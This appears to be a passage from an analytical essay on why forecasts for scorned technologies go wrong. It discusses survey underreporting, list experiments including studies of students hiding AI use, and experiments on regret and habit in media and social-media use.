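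Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display, had a much worse reputation. Google began selling it to selected buyers in 2013 for $1,500. Strangers worried about being filmed, and wearers could not easily hide the device. Some bars banned it, critics called its wearers "Glassholes", and Google ended sales to consumers in January 2015. In the previous section's model, the stigma of using Glass was greater than the stigma of admitting an interest in it, so a forecaster had good reason to expect the scorn to reduce sales. Google never published sales figures, so it is hard to say how wrong any particular forecast was.

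The numbers are firmer for the AI Pin, an assistant that users wore on their chests. Its maker, Humane, hoped to sell 100,000 in 2024 but had only about 10,000 orders by early April. Reviewers then harshly criticized it as slow and unreliable. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP and announced that the pins would stop working. Much of the criticism came from people who had tried the product, and it fairly described what buyers would get.

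Newer AI products need the same records as older ones before they are counted as examples of forecasts that were too low or too high. In 2025, the makers of Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and sends companionable messages, advertised it in the New York subway, and passers-by covered the posters in insults. That autumn, OpenAI and Meta launched feeds of AI-generated video, and people complained about "slop". The hostility is easy to document in both cases, but a researcher would also need a forecast from before the launch and a count of people still using the product months later, since first-week downloads mostly reflect curiosity.

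### How the cases line up

| | Forecast or plan too low | Forecast or plan too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparaged** | Social telephone calls (no numerical forecast); erotic chat on the Minitel (scorn came after the boom) | Google Glass (no published sales count); Humane's AI Pin (much of the scorn came after launch) |
| **Admired, or not much disparaged** | E-mail on the early Internet; text messages; mobile phones (forecast known from retellings) | Picturephone; Viewtron and Gateway; number of French homes with a Minitel |

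Every cell of the table contains at least one case, so scorn is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low forecast. The table can't show whether scorn makes a low forecast more likely, because the cases are too few, they were chosen for being well known, and the two with the most complete records, the Picturephone and American videotex, both concern products that people admired.

The columns also differ in who made the forecasts, which has nothing to do with reputation. The forecasts that were too high came mostly from companies selling the product, or from people caught up in those companies' enthusiasm. Most of those that were too low came from people who were planning for some other use and gave little thought to the one they underestimated. Roberts was building a network to share computers, and French officials were building one to distribute information. A company that wants funding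 for a scorned product will predict high sales too, as Humane did. Comparing an inventor's hopes for one product with an official's neglect of another therefore reveals very little about how scorn affects forecasts.

### Why memorable cases mislead

Suppose forecasters predict that each of ten mocked products will reach 20% of households. Two become hits and reach 60%, and the other eight reach 10%. The average outcome is 20%, so the forecasters have no overall bias. But someone who writes a book about the two hits will report that experts underestimated each by 40 percentage points. A historian of flops could study the other eight and conclude that experts are always 10 points too optimistic.

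Nearly every collection of famous bad predictions is skewed by hindsight. The Minitel is famous because it was an exception. Feenberg notes that almost every other public videotex system had failed despite glowing predictions, so a reader who knows only the French story would overestimate how often such projects succeeded. Failures are recorded selectively too. The Picturephone and Viewtron lost enough money for people to write about them, but nobody writes about a gadget that sold four hundred units and vanished. Correct predictions that a ridiculous product would flop are remembered least of all.

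Hindsight can also make a product seem more disparaged than it was. After a technology succeeds, writers look for people who sneered at it, and they can find a few for almost any invention. Some of the best-known sneers have no traceable source. Unless writers search just as hard for sneers at forgotten products, successful technologies will seem to have been unusually unpopular.

### Errors that depend on the date

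*Amara's law*, named after the American forecaster Roy Amara, is the claim that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Odlyzko quotes a similar maxim from a book by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, with one year as the short run and five or ten as the long run. Fidler mentions a version with longer periods, the forecaster Paul Saffo's thirty-year rule. Under this rule, a new technology often fails in its first decade, gains ground in its second despite many failures, and becomes commonplace in its third.

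A forecast can be too high at first and too low later if it assumes steady growth when adoption actually starts slowly and then speeds up. For example, a forecaster might expect a product to gain two percentage points of the population each year, reaching 10% after five years and 30% after fifteen. If actual use is 3% after five years and 60% after fifteen, the forecast is more than three times the actual figure at five years and half of it at fifteen. The assumption of steady growth causes both errors, regardless of what people think of the product.

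Respectable technologies fit this pattern well. Booz Allen's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion for electronic shopping was much too high for the mid-1990s, but American online sales reached $70 billion less than a decade later. Video calls failed in the 1970s and are now routine. Amara's law can therefore explain many stories of mocked products that later succeeded. If critics mock a product while its growth is slow, and a historian checks the figures after growth speeds up, the critics will seem to have missed hidden demand even though they only judged the product early.

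The law does not specify when the short run ends, so almost any history fits it if one can choose afterwards when to measure. To test it against an explanation based on scorn, a researcher would have to fix the interval in advance, for example at ten years, and compare disparaged and respectable products over that interval. Only a difference between the two groups would be evidence about scorn.

### What a fair sample would look like

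The researcher would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every consumer communication or entertainment product that a trade magazine announced between two dates. Most of the names would be unfamiliar, and the list is useful because it includes them. The researcher would then apply the criteria for public disparagement set out earlier, removing product names from the press coverage so that raters don't recognise the famous ones. Later scorn, such as that for the Minitel, wouldn't count.

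Each forecast would need a number, a date and a target year, and the researcher would compare it with actual use in that year, in the forecaster's unit. Scoring errors as ratios would be sensible, because one great success could otherwise decide the result of the whole study. The Picturephone forecast for 1975 was about 200 times too high and the famous mobile phone forecast was more than 100 times too low, so the two errors are roughly similar as ratios. Counted in users, the mobile phone error would be about a thousand times larger. The researcher should also separate forecasts by makers, consultants and independent observers, so that a seller's optimism about one product is never compared with an outsider's indifference to another.

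The sample would also have to be fairly large. Suppose forecasts are too low for 50% of respectable products and 70% of disparaged ones. A researcher would need about 93 products of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In practice the number would be higher, because products fail in groups. Viewtron and Gateway closed in the same year for many of the same reasons, so counting them as two independent failures would exaggerate the evidence.

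## What people report compared with what they do

A forecaster who suspects that people are hiding their use of a product needs to know how much to add to the survey figure. Researchers can compare people's answers about television and phone use with records of what they did. The errors are large, but most seem to have little to do with shame.

### Answers checked against meters and logs

In 2000 a large election survey asked Americans how many days in the past week they had watched the national network news. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) compared their answers with Nielsen ratings, which come from meters attached to the televisions of about 5,000 households. For most of the year the answers implied a nightly audience of 85 to 110 million people, while the meters recorded 30 to 35 million. Adults under 35 exaggerated most. About 35% of them reported watching on an average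 day, but the meters recorded below 5%.

In a separate study, Prior found no evidence that people overstate how much news they watch in order to look well informed. The errors seem to come from how people estimate. Hardly anyone can recall every broadcast, so people infer an answer from what they know about themselves, and someone who finds politics interesting concludes that they must watch often. Jerit et al. (2016) confirmed this with an experiment that randomly assigned people's exposure to media, and also found that people underreported what they had seen because they had forgotten it.

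If this explanation is right, the same habit could lead people to honestly underreport how much they watch disreputable shows. A man who calls a dating show garbage may not think of himself as someone who watches that kind of thing, and may sincerely guess that he watches it three nights a week when he watches all seven.

Surveys that get the level wrong can still track change. When Prior divided the survey figures by three, they followed the Nielsen trend fairly closely, including a rise of almost a quarter between late summer and the November election. A forecaster with one good set of meter readings could use cheaper surveys to track later changes in the audience. But the right divisor was about two for people over 55 and more than eight for people under 35, so a single correction would become inaccurate if the audience's age mix changed.

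*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies of digital media use that had both people's own estimates and logs from their devices or accounts. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The paper also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 samples. The averages were within 5% of each other in only three samples. People reported too much use in 23 samples and too little in the other 23.

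Shame alone doesn't easily explain that even split. If people were mainly embarrassed about how long they spend on their phones, most samples would have underreported their use. Across all the studies, reported use was 1.21 times logged use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so the typical error could be in either direction. Logs are also imperfect, since some tools count background apps as active use. And people who agree to share their logs may have less to hide than those who refuse, so the comparisons are probably a better measure of memory than of concealment.

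Memory should matter less when the question is whether someone uses a product at all. A woman may not know how many minutes she spent talking to an AI companion last week, but she presumably knows that she has one, so if she denies having one, forgetfulness is unlikely to be the reason.

### Hiding one answer in a list

Researchers rarely have logs for embarrassing behaviour, so they have devised ways to ask about it without making anyone confess. One of the most common is the *list experiment*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people watched a dating show last week, and recruits 1,000 people:

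1. The researcher randomly assigns 500 people to a control group and shows them four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have visited Canada". They report how many are true of them, without saying which.
2. The other 500 see the same four statements plus a fifth, "I watched a dating show last week", and also report only a number.
3. The researcher compares the averages. If the control group averages 1.80 and the other group 2.05, the extra 0.25 must come from the fifth statement, so an estimated 25% watched the show.
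4. The researcher asks the control group directly whether they watched it. If 15% say yes, the estimated underreporting is 10 percentage points.

Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the statement about dating shows applies to them. Someone who answers "five" reveals that all the statements do, so researchers try to include one harmless statement that is true of nearly everyone and one that is true of hardly anyone. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change their responses to the other four. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of ways to reduce social desirability bias, warns that such techniques sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

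The larger drawback is that the estimate is noisy, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add variation to their answers. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around the 25% estimate would be roughly 14% to 36%. That range includes the 15% who admitted watching, so a researcher could not be confident that anybody had lied.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that estimates from list experiments typically have about 14 times the variance of estimates from direct questions. A list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting underreporting only if the underreporting exceeds 16 percentage points.

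Blair and colleagues also collected every list experiment they could find from the technique's first three decades, including unpublished ones. In 264 of them, researchers had expected people to misreport and asked a direct question for comparison. Where researchers expected underreporting, it averaged only 3.5 points, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points. For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the average bias was indistinguishable from zero, which surprised the researchers.

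The average was larger, at 12 points, in the 68 studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate. But 21 of those studies concerned support for authoritarian governments, where an unwelcome answer can lead to prison, so the average probably overstates how much people exaggerate their interest in respectable products. It therefore may not mean that forecasters should worry more about praise for these products than about scorn for embarrassing ones.

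Most of the studies behind these averages were about politics, and few resemble a question about a consumer product. Many were too small to detect moderate bias, and the researchers think the safest conclusion is that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics. They also estimate that for 95% of topics where one would expect underreporting, the true bias lies between 26 points of underreporting and 19 points of overreporting. Neither a list nor an anonymous form can reveal habits that people won't admit even to themselves.

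Even when a survey is only a few percentage points too low, a large share of users may also be denying their use. Underreporting in points equals the share of people who do something multiplied by the share of them who deny it. If one user in five denies using a product, the survey figure will be 10 points too low when half the population uses it, but only one point too low when 5% do. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use. For a product with few users, it makes more sense to estimate what fraction of them would deny using it than to add a fixed number of points to the survey figure.

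### Students who cheat with ChatGPT

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. They divided 1,386 undergraduates into three groups. The control group saw four statements about student life, such as having received a top mark or planning to take summer courses. A second group saw the same four plus one about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and the third saw the same four plus one about intending to do so.

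The control group agreed with 1.821 statements on average, and the group whose list included the statement about past cheating agreed with 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7% of students had cheated. When Nguyen and Goto asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted cheating, so about 60% of the students who had cheated seem to have denied it.

The 14-point gap is an imprecise estimate, however, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 28 points. Results for smaller groups are even less precise. The reported differences imply that about minus 10% of women in their first two years had cheated, an impossible figure that shows how noisy a list experiment becomes when its sample is split into small groups.

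Fear of punishment, as well as shame, gives students a reason to hide cheating. The university fails first offenders in the subject concerned, can expel repeat offenders, and reminds students of these penalties every semester. Someone who admits to an interviewer that they use an AI companion risks embarrassment but usually no official penalty, so it would be rash to assume that 60% of companion users also deny it.

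Students did not appear to underreport their intentions to cheat with ChatGPT. The list experiment implied that 21.6% intended to, and 22.5% said so when asked directly. Perhaps they felt safer admitting to a plan than to an offence. The estimates are too noisy to be sure that the gap for intentions differs from the gap for past cheating. The finding still matters for forecasting, because surveys about new products measure intentions, and evidence that people conceal past behaviour does not necessarily show that they conceal what they would do.

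Indirect methods don't always produce alarming figures. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used one in a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. At least 9% of those who used AI reported cheating with it. Chirikov told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the numbers were conservative because students had to recognise that what they did was against the rules. The definition of cheating could easily affect the result more than the method of asking.

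### The 60% and the 90%

Surveys of AI use in similar settings can disagree by as much as 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas investigated whether social desirability bias could be the reason. In an anonymous survey, they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI, including which systems they used and how many days a week. They also used indirect questioning, asking students about their peers' use.

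About 60% of students surveyed said they used AI themselves, while about 90% said their peers did. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that students most often reported using it zero to one day a week, while their median answer about others was four to five days.

The researchers then described this gap to 98 other undergraduates in an online survey and asked them to explain it, in their own words and by answering direct questions. Most of the explanations concerned shame and looking incompetent. According to The Hechinger Report, students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you are "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently". One thought that people feared expulsion. Another suggested instead that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most students were using AI.

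The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* explains that students and their peers belong to the same population, so students' reports of their own AI use and of their peers' use should be estimates of the same thing. Ling and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap between the two figures. Imas believes the true figure is close to 90%, partly from walking to the back of a lecture hall and seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops.

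That works only if students know what their peers do. Whatever the true figure is, underreporting and overestimation have to add up to 30 points:

| Share who really use AI | Users who denied it | Overestimate of peers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One in three | None |
| 75% | One in five | 15 points |
| 60% | None | 30 points |

The survey can't show which row is correct. Students are known to overestimate how much their peers drink, and AI use is also easy to overestimate because frequent users are more likely to be seen using it. Suppose half of students use AI one day a week and the other half five days, for an average of three. On any given day, five of every six users an observer sees will be heavy users. An observer who judged by those users would put the average above four days, which is about what the Chicago students guessed.

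The survey's wording could also explain the gap. By Imas's account, the survey asked students to consider a representative friend, and The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as those who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, then a typical student does, so everyone could honestly and correctly say yes about their peers while only 60% said yes about themselves. The question about days per week is less open to this objection, although it compares the most common answer about oneself with the median answer about others, which are different kinds of average.

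The students' explanations are good evidence that AI use carried a stigma on campus, but weaker evidence of how many people lied, because the 98 students had no special knowledge of what the first 338 did. People who learn that 60% admit to something and 90% attribute it to others will easily think of embarrassment, whether or not it explains the gap. Still, other research suggests that students choose whom to tell about their AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral (2026)*, a study of 19 computing students, found this kind of selective disclosure. Its researchers had students conduct the interviews because they expected shame and guilt to make people less open with faculty.

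Surveys at other universities make some underreporting at Chicago plausible. Contractor and Reyes's *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that more than 80% of students at a selective American college had used AI for academic work within two years of ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives* reports that 87.5% of 326 Harvard undergraduates said they used generative AI. It would be odd if Chicago students used it so much less. But these figures also came from asking students directly, so direct questions can produce high numbers, at least where people feel free to answer. *Research paper (2026)* describes a survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher in which 84% of students reported using generative AI at least once a week by spring 2026.

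To divide the 30 points properly, a researcher would need survey answers and usage logs from the same students, with the logs covering phones and personal accounts as well as university computers. Even then, the students most anxious to hide their use might refuse to share their logs.

### Asking what other people would pay

The economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood developed a form of indirect questioning for prices, called *inferred valuation*, in which researchers ask people to predict what others would pay for something rather than what they would pay themselves. Lusk and Norwood were concerned with goods that people get moral credit for buying, where respondents might tell an interviewer they would pay more than they would spend in a shop. With a scorned product, people should instead understate what they would pay, so their predictions about others should be higher than their statements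 about themselves.

People's predictions about others are often too high, and Frederick found this even for ordinary goods that nobody is ashamed to want. A forecaster who treated the whole difference between people's answers about themselves and their predictions about others as hidden demand would therefore find hidden demand for almost everything.

Comparison with a less embarrassing product can help separate stigma from people's ordinary overestimation of what others would pay. Suppose people say they would pay $5 a month for an AI companion but expect others to pay $10, while for a language-learning app they say $5 and expect others to pay $7. The $2 difference for the app can't reflect much embarrassment, so it is a reasonable allowance for ordinary overestimation. The remaining $3 of the companion's $5 difference might be due to stigma, but it might also have other causes, such as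 a stereotype that other people are lonelier than oneself.

Ling and colleagues could have applied the same check by asking students about their own and their peers' use of respectable software that is just as visible on laptops. If 60% said they used it and 90% said their peers did, shame would not be needed to explain the gap in reported AI use. If the two figures matched, the case for underreporting of AI use would be much stronger.

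### How much a forecaster can correct

| What the survey asks | Likely error | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| How often people watch the news | Too high | Divide by 3, or by more for young adults |
| How much people use phones or social media | Either direction | None on average, but a wider range |
| Whether people do something embarrassing | Too low | Add 3 or 4 points, or less if few people do it |
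| Whether people have done something punishable | Too low | Add about 14 points, though anything from 0 to 28 is plausible |
| What other people do or would pay | Often too high | Subtract the gap for a comparable respectable product |

The correction for news comes from American television in 2000, and the one for punishable behaviour comes from a single university, so forecasters should not apply either number far outside those settings. They can apply the method more widely by finding records for a similar product and audience, calculating the ratio between those records and the matching survey answers, and using it to correct the new survey.

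Estimates of how common a rare behaviour is depend heavily on the share of users who deny it. If 10% of people admit to using an AI companion and one user in five denies it, the true figure is 12.5%. If 60% of users deny it, as the Vietnamese students apparently did with cheating, the true figure is 25%. The evidence here doesn't establish which denial rate is closer to the real one for AI companions.

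For a new product, forecasters have only people's stated intentions, and there is less reason to adjust these for shame. Suppose 30% of people say they would use a scorned product. Adding the average underreporting found in list experiments raises that to 33% or 34%. The survey would have to be 20 points too low for the true figure to be 50%, as in the earlier example of a product that people use only in private. If topics vary as Blair and colleagues estimate, underreporting would be that large in only about 7% of them. A forecaster who suspects such a large gap can run a list experiment, which would have a better than 80% chance of detecting it with 1,000 respondents.

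## Experiments that separate embarrassment from regret

A list experiment can show that people deny watching a dating show, but not whether they are glad to watch it. To find that out, a researcher has to offer viewers a way to watch in private, which embarrassed viewers would value, or a lock on the television, which regretful viewers would value.

Most of the relevant experiments on media either offer people a way to lock themselves out or vary when they choose. These experiments concern films, news and social media, which people complain about but are seldom very ashamed of using, so they provide more evidence about regret than about embarrassment.

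### Films for tonight and films for next week

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people a choice of 24 films, some serious, such as *Schindler's List*, and some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. A light film was picked by 66% of people when they chose for the same evening, 37% when they chose for the following Wednesday, and 29% when they chose for the Wednesday after that.

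The paper's explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose a light film gives 5 points of pleasure on the night, while a serious one loses 2 points for the effort of watching it but gives 9 points of satisfaction afterwards. A person choosing a week ahead values the serious film at 7 points and picks it. On the night itself, if she counts anything later at half its value, the serious film is worth only 2.5 points to her, and she picks the light one. A wish to look cultured can't easily explain this switch, because it gives people as much reason to pick *Schindler's List* for tonight as for next week.

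The researchers found a similar pattern with lottery tickets. People chose more instant-win tickets, and fewer for a later prize draw, when they picked tickets one at a time than when they picked several at once. Neither kind of ticket is obviously more respectable, which is another reason to doubt that pride explains the result. But a taste for variety may explain some of the difference. Read and colleagues also found that people who choose several films together tend to pick a mixture, which is likely to include something serious.

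It is less clear that anyone regretted the light films. In an email included in Farrell's *More on Netflix* (2004), Hunt Stilwell doubts that films fit the paper's division into "virtues" and "vices", because a viewer loses little except time by watching a light film. Read and colleagues themselves end by asking whether choosing in advance or choosing one at a time comes closer to what people "really" want, a question that anyone trying to model inconsistent preferences has to face.

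### Serious films that sat on the shelf

Customers who rent films by post choose them days before watching them, so a rental company's records contain both decisions. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three DVDs at a time, with no late fees.

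To decide which films were serious, the researchers paid 145 Americans to rate how much each film was one people *should* watch and how much it was one they would *want* to watch. The ratings covered 500 of the company's films, and the researchers estimated scores for the rest from genre, age and other features.

Customers kept serious films slightly longer. They held the average DVD for 12 days, and each standard deviation towards the "should" end of the scale added 2%, or about six hours. The researchers predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary near that end, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, which was near the other.

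They also looked at pairs of films that customers had ordered one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more serious of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the lighter one. The gap fell to 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for differences between customers and in the films' lengths. These figures probably understate the effect, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived and so had no chance to change their minds. Even so, customers usually returned films in the order they had requested them.

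Since Quickflix's customers chose and watched at home, embarrassment in front of an interviewer can't explain the delay. But they might have sensibly kept a serious film for the rare evening that suited it. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the delay shrank with experience. For a customer who had rented one standard deviation more films than average, each step towards the serious end added about 1.3% to the holding time instead of 2.1%. That looks like people learning to correct a mistake, although they could also have been learning which serious films they would be in the mood for.

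The researchers then asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had returned films out of order. About 65% said the lighter film had been more appealing at the time, and 31% said they had been saving the serious one for the right mood. So perhaps a third of what looks like weak will was planning, or at least felt like it to the renters.

### Complaining about bad news and reading it

*Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka, 2013) tested whether people who complain about the news secretly enjoy what they complain about. The researchers told about 100 students at McGill University in Montreal that their eye movements would be tracked during some television news. They asked the students to first read whatever they liked on a news website, supposedly to give the equipment a baseline. There was no eye-tracking software, and the researchers were recording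 which stories the students opened when they thought nobody was interested in their choices.

Each student saw 30 stories about Canadian politics and opened about three. The paper reports that students opened 10.5% of the negative stories and 8.5% of the positive ones. But its counts show 141 openings for 1,483 negative stories (9.5%) and 66 for 601 neutral ones (11%), by which neutral stories were opened most often. After the researchers adjusted for each story's position on the page and whether it concerned policy or political strategy, negative stories were opened more often than positive ones, but the difference passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. It appeared only in stories about strategy, such as polls and campaign tactics, and tone made no difference for stories about policy.

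Students later said how much they agreed that the media are "too negative and cynical about politicians and politics". Their answers didn't predict which stories they had opened. With so few students, though, the study could have missed a fairly strong connection.

Even a firm result would have been weak evidence of hypocrisy, because a student can think that newspapers print too much bad news and still want to know about a voting scandal. The researchers suspect that people choose negative stories because they are informative. In support of this, Canadian students preferred negative stories while foreign students, who had less at stake, did not, although this difference was also only marginally significant. A reader who opens a story because it is useful has no reason to hide the choice or regret it. To detect regret, the researchers would have needed to offer students something like a filter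 for the next day's news and see whether they used it.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, made an offer of that kind to about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people found especially tempting. Participants installed software that recorded every five seconds which app they had open, but not what they viewed in it. At the start they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

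The researchers randomly gave some participants a bonus for cutting down, and independently gave some the ability to set limits. They used the bonus to measure habit, which in this study means that using something more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Such a habit isn't necessarily bad, since playing chess can also become one.

The researchers offered a quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over a three-week period, which worked out at $2.50 for each hour given up. These participants learned of the offer three weeks before the period began. The researchers compared them before, during and after the period with participants who had no bonus.

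| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payment | 5 minutes less | Whether people prepare by weakening the habit early |
| During payment | 56 minutes less | How much use people will give up for $2.50 an hour |
| Just after payment ended | 19 minutes less | How strong the habit is |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less | How quickly the effect fades |

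Participants kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. They understood this well enough to predict the lasting effect quite accurately, but they hardly acted on it. Someone who knows that she will soon be paid to use her phone less, and that cutting down gets easier with practice, should start early. The reduction before payment began was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who took full account of their habits.

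The researchers used app limits to measure self-control problems. They gave 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily maximum for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit could get more time after waiting between two and twenty minutes, but some couldn't get more at all. Nobody was paid to set a limit. A person who is content with how much she will use Facebook tomorrow has no reason to make using it harder, so the tool should appeal only to people who expect to use more than they would like.

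The tool appealed to most participants. In the final three weeks, 78% of those with the tool still had limits that would have restricted their original use. Access to the tool cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The reduction would have been about 53 minutes if people had obeyed their limits, but they often asked for extra time. About half of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone.

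People might set a limit to impress a researcher. The surveys encouraged this to some extent, because they asked participants for their ideal screen time and then walked them through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool would have had less effect without those steps. But participants kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, and 58% were willing to give up some money to keep the tool for another three weeks. They gave up $4.20 on average. Someone who was merely embarrassed about using Facebook would seem to have little reason to do that, since the limits didn't hide their use from anyone.

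### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a summary for policymakers, describes this as about a third of social media use, although the six apps include web browsers. Limits reduced participants' use by 16%, roughly half the estimate, and the difference comes from a model.

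In the model, a person planning tomorrow's use values *x* minutes at *u*(*x*). When tomorrow comes, she chooses as if those minutes were worth

*u*(*x*) + *γx*

where *γ* is the strength of temptation. If *γ* is zero, she does what she would have chosen in advance. If it is large, she spends time that she would have preferred to spend on something else. The researchers assume that the limits removed all of this temptation, which makes their estimate cautious, because people who kept asking for extra time were presumably still tempted.

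Habit then multiplies the effect, because a person who gives in to temptation today wants more tomorrow, even if she isn't especially tempted then. If temptation directly adds 22 minutes a day, and each extra minute of usual daily use makes her want another 0.54 minutes, the 22 minutes add about 12, those 12 add about 6, and so on until the total reaches about 48. By the model's estimate, use would eventually fall by that much without self-control problems, a drop of 31% from the original 153 minutes.

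The 22-minute estimate comes from a randomised comparison, so it is more reliable than the 31% estimate, which also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to prices. The 31% could be too low because the model doesn't account for the possibility that when one person uses Instagram less, her friends have less reason to use it.

At the start of the study, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. The rest said too much and wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. Averaged over all participants, the desired cut was about a fifth. Yet participants without a bonus or limits underestimated their future use of the six apps by only 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People who regret a habit can still know that they will keep it up. A forecaster who asks "How much would you like to use this?" may therefore get a much lower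 answer than one who asks "How much will you use it?", even if everyone answers honestly.

When participants made these predictions, they had used the apps for years, the researchers had just told them how much they had used them lately, and they could earn money for being accurate. People surveyed about a new product, such as an AI companion they have never tried, would lack these advantages.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

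A limit on one person's phone doesn't help if she uses an app because her friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues therefore asked students at American colleges to value TikTok and Instagram in two ways. In one question, a student considered deactivating her own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs, and in the other, everyone would leave. Bursztyn told Marketplace (*New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t*, 2023) that the researchers asked students whether they wanted to keep things as they were or deactivate their classmates' accounts along with their own, and what they would pay for this.

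The researchers attached real incentives to the choices, so students had a reason to answer carefully. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 took part. The later TikTok figures come from The Hamilton Project (2026), which published that brief, and the earlier ones from a 2023 summary of the working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

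| Average for users, four weeks | Value of keeping one's own account while others stay | What they would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2023 figures | $59 | $28 |
| TikTok, later figures | $55 | $24 |
| Instagram, 2023 figures | $47 | $10 |

The two columns are consistent because they involve different comparisons. Suppose the average user values a campus without TikTok at zero. She would pay $24 to get there, so she is at −$24 while everyone is using the app. Leaving alone would make her $55 worse off, at −$79. She therefore stays, although she would prefer that nobody on campus used it.

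The $55 measures demand because it reflects the choice she faces, in which her classmates will be on TikTok tonight whether or not she opens it. The $24 comes closer to measuring welfare because it compares her life with the product to her life without it. Economists usually estimate a product's benefit from figures like the $55, and by that standard TikTok and Instagram make students better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues included the harm to people who don't use the apps, the estimated benefit was negative.

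Users disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In the 2023 figures, 64% of active TikTok users were worse off because the app existed, compared with only 48% of active Instagram users, so around half of active Instagram users were not in a trap.

Students might have paid to remove TikTok for reasons other than their own interests. Some may have thought it was bad for their classmates, and some may have liked the idea of hurting a large company. Testing for such motives requires a product that people use for its own sake, and the studies' registry entry, Bursztyn's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), lists navigation apps as a comparison. Few people use a navigation app because they fear being the only one without it, so students who would also pay to abolish navigation apps would probably be motivated by something other than a fear of missing out.

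What people expect to replace the product also matters. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared a proposed US ban on TikTok with a single user's departure. People valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok together, presumably because their friends would be on those apps too. A student who would pay for TikTok to disappear might therefore be hoping to meet the same people on Instagram, and wouldn't necessarily want a campus without social media.

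The results for students who want $55 to leave TikTok and adults who pay for limits on their phones are compatible, because the students were valuing the whole app while the adults wanted to cut only some of their phone use. A person might place a high value on her first twenty minutes a day and regret the second hour. In *Digital Addiction*, people gave up 39% of their use for a bonus of $2.50 an hour but kept the rest, which fits this interpretation.

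### Predicting use and judging benefit

A forecaster needs only data on people's behaviour to predict how many will use TikTok next month, either logs of past use or evidence of what they would have to be paid to stop. Users who feel embarrassed, regretful or trapped all count equally. A forecaster who subtracted 31% from expected use because people regret that much of it would end up 31% too low, unless something was about to help them resist.

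People's reasons for disparaging a technology they use matter to a forecast when a change that could affect its use is coming. If phone makers introduced limits that were hard to override, people would cut back on use they regret but not on use that only embarrasses them. If a school banned an app for everybody, students who had felt trapped might not miss it much. A few people quitting would probably make less difference. The Hamilton Project reports that users still valued access to TikTok at $39 on average when fewer other students on campus used it, so many of them would have had a reason to stay.

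Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a product benefits its users. A person who refuses to quit TikTok while others stay on it may enjoy it, dread what she would miss, or both. Judging the benefit also requires knowing whether she would restrict her own use tomorrow and whether she would prefer that nobody had the product. Even those answers are only preferences, and people can be mistaken about what would make their lives better.

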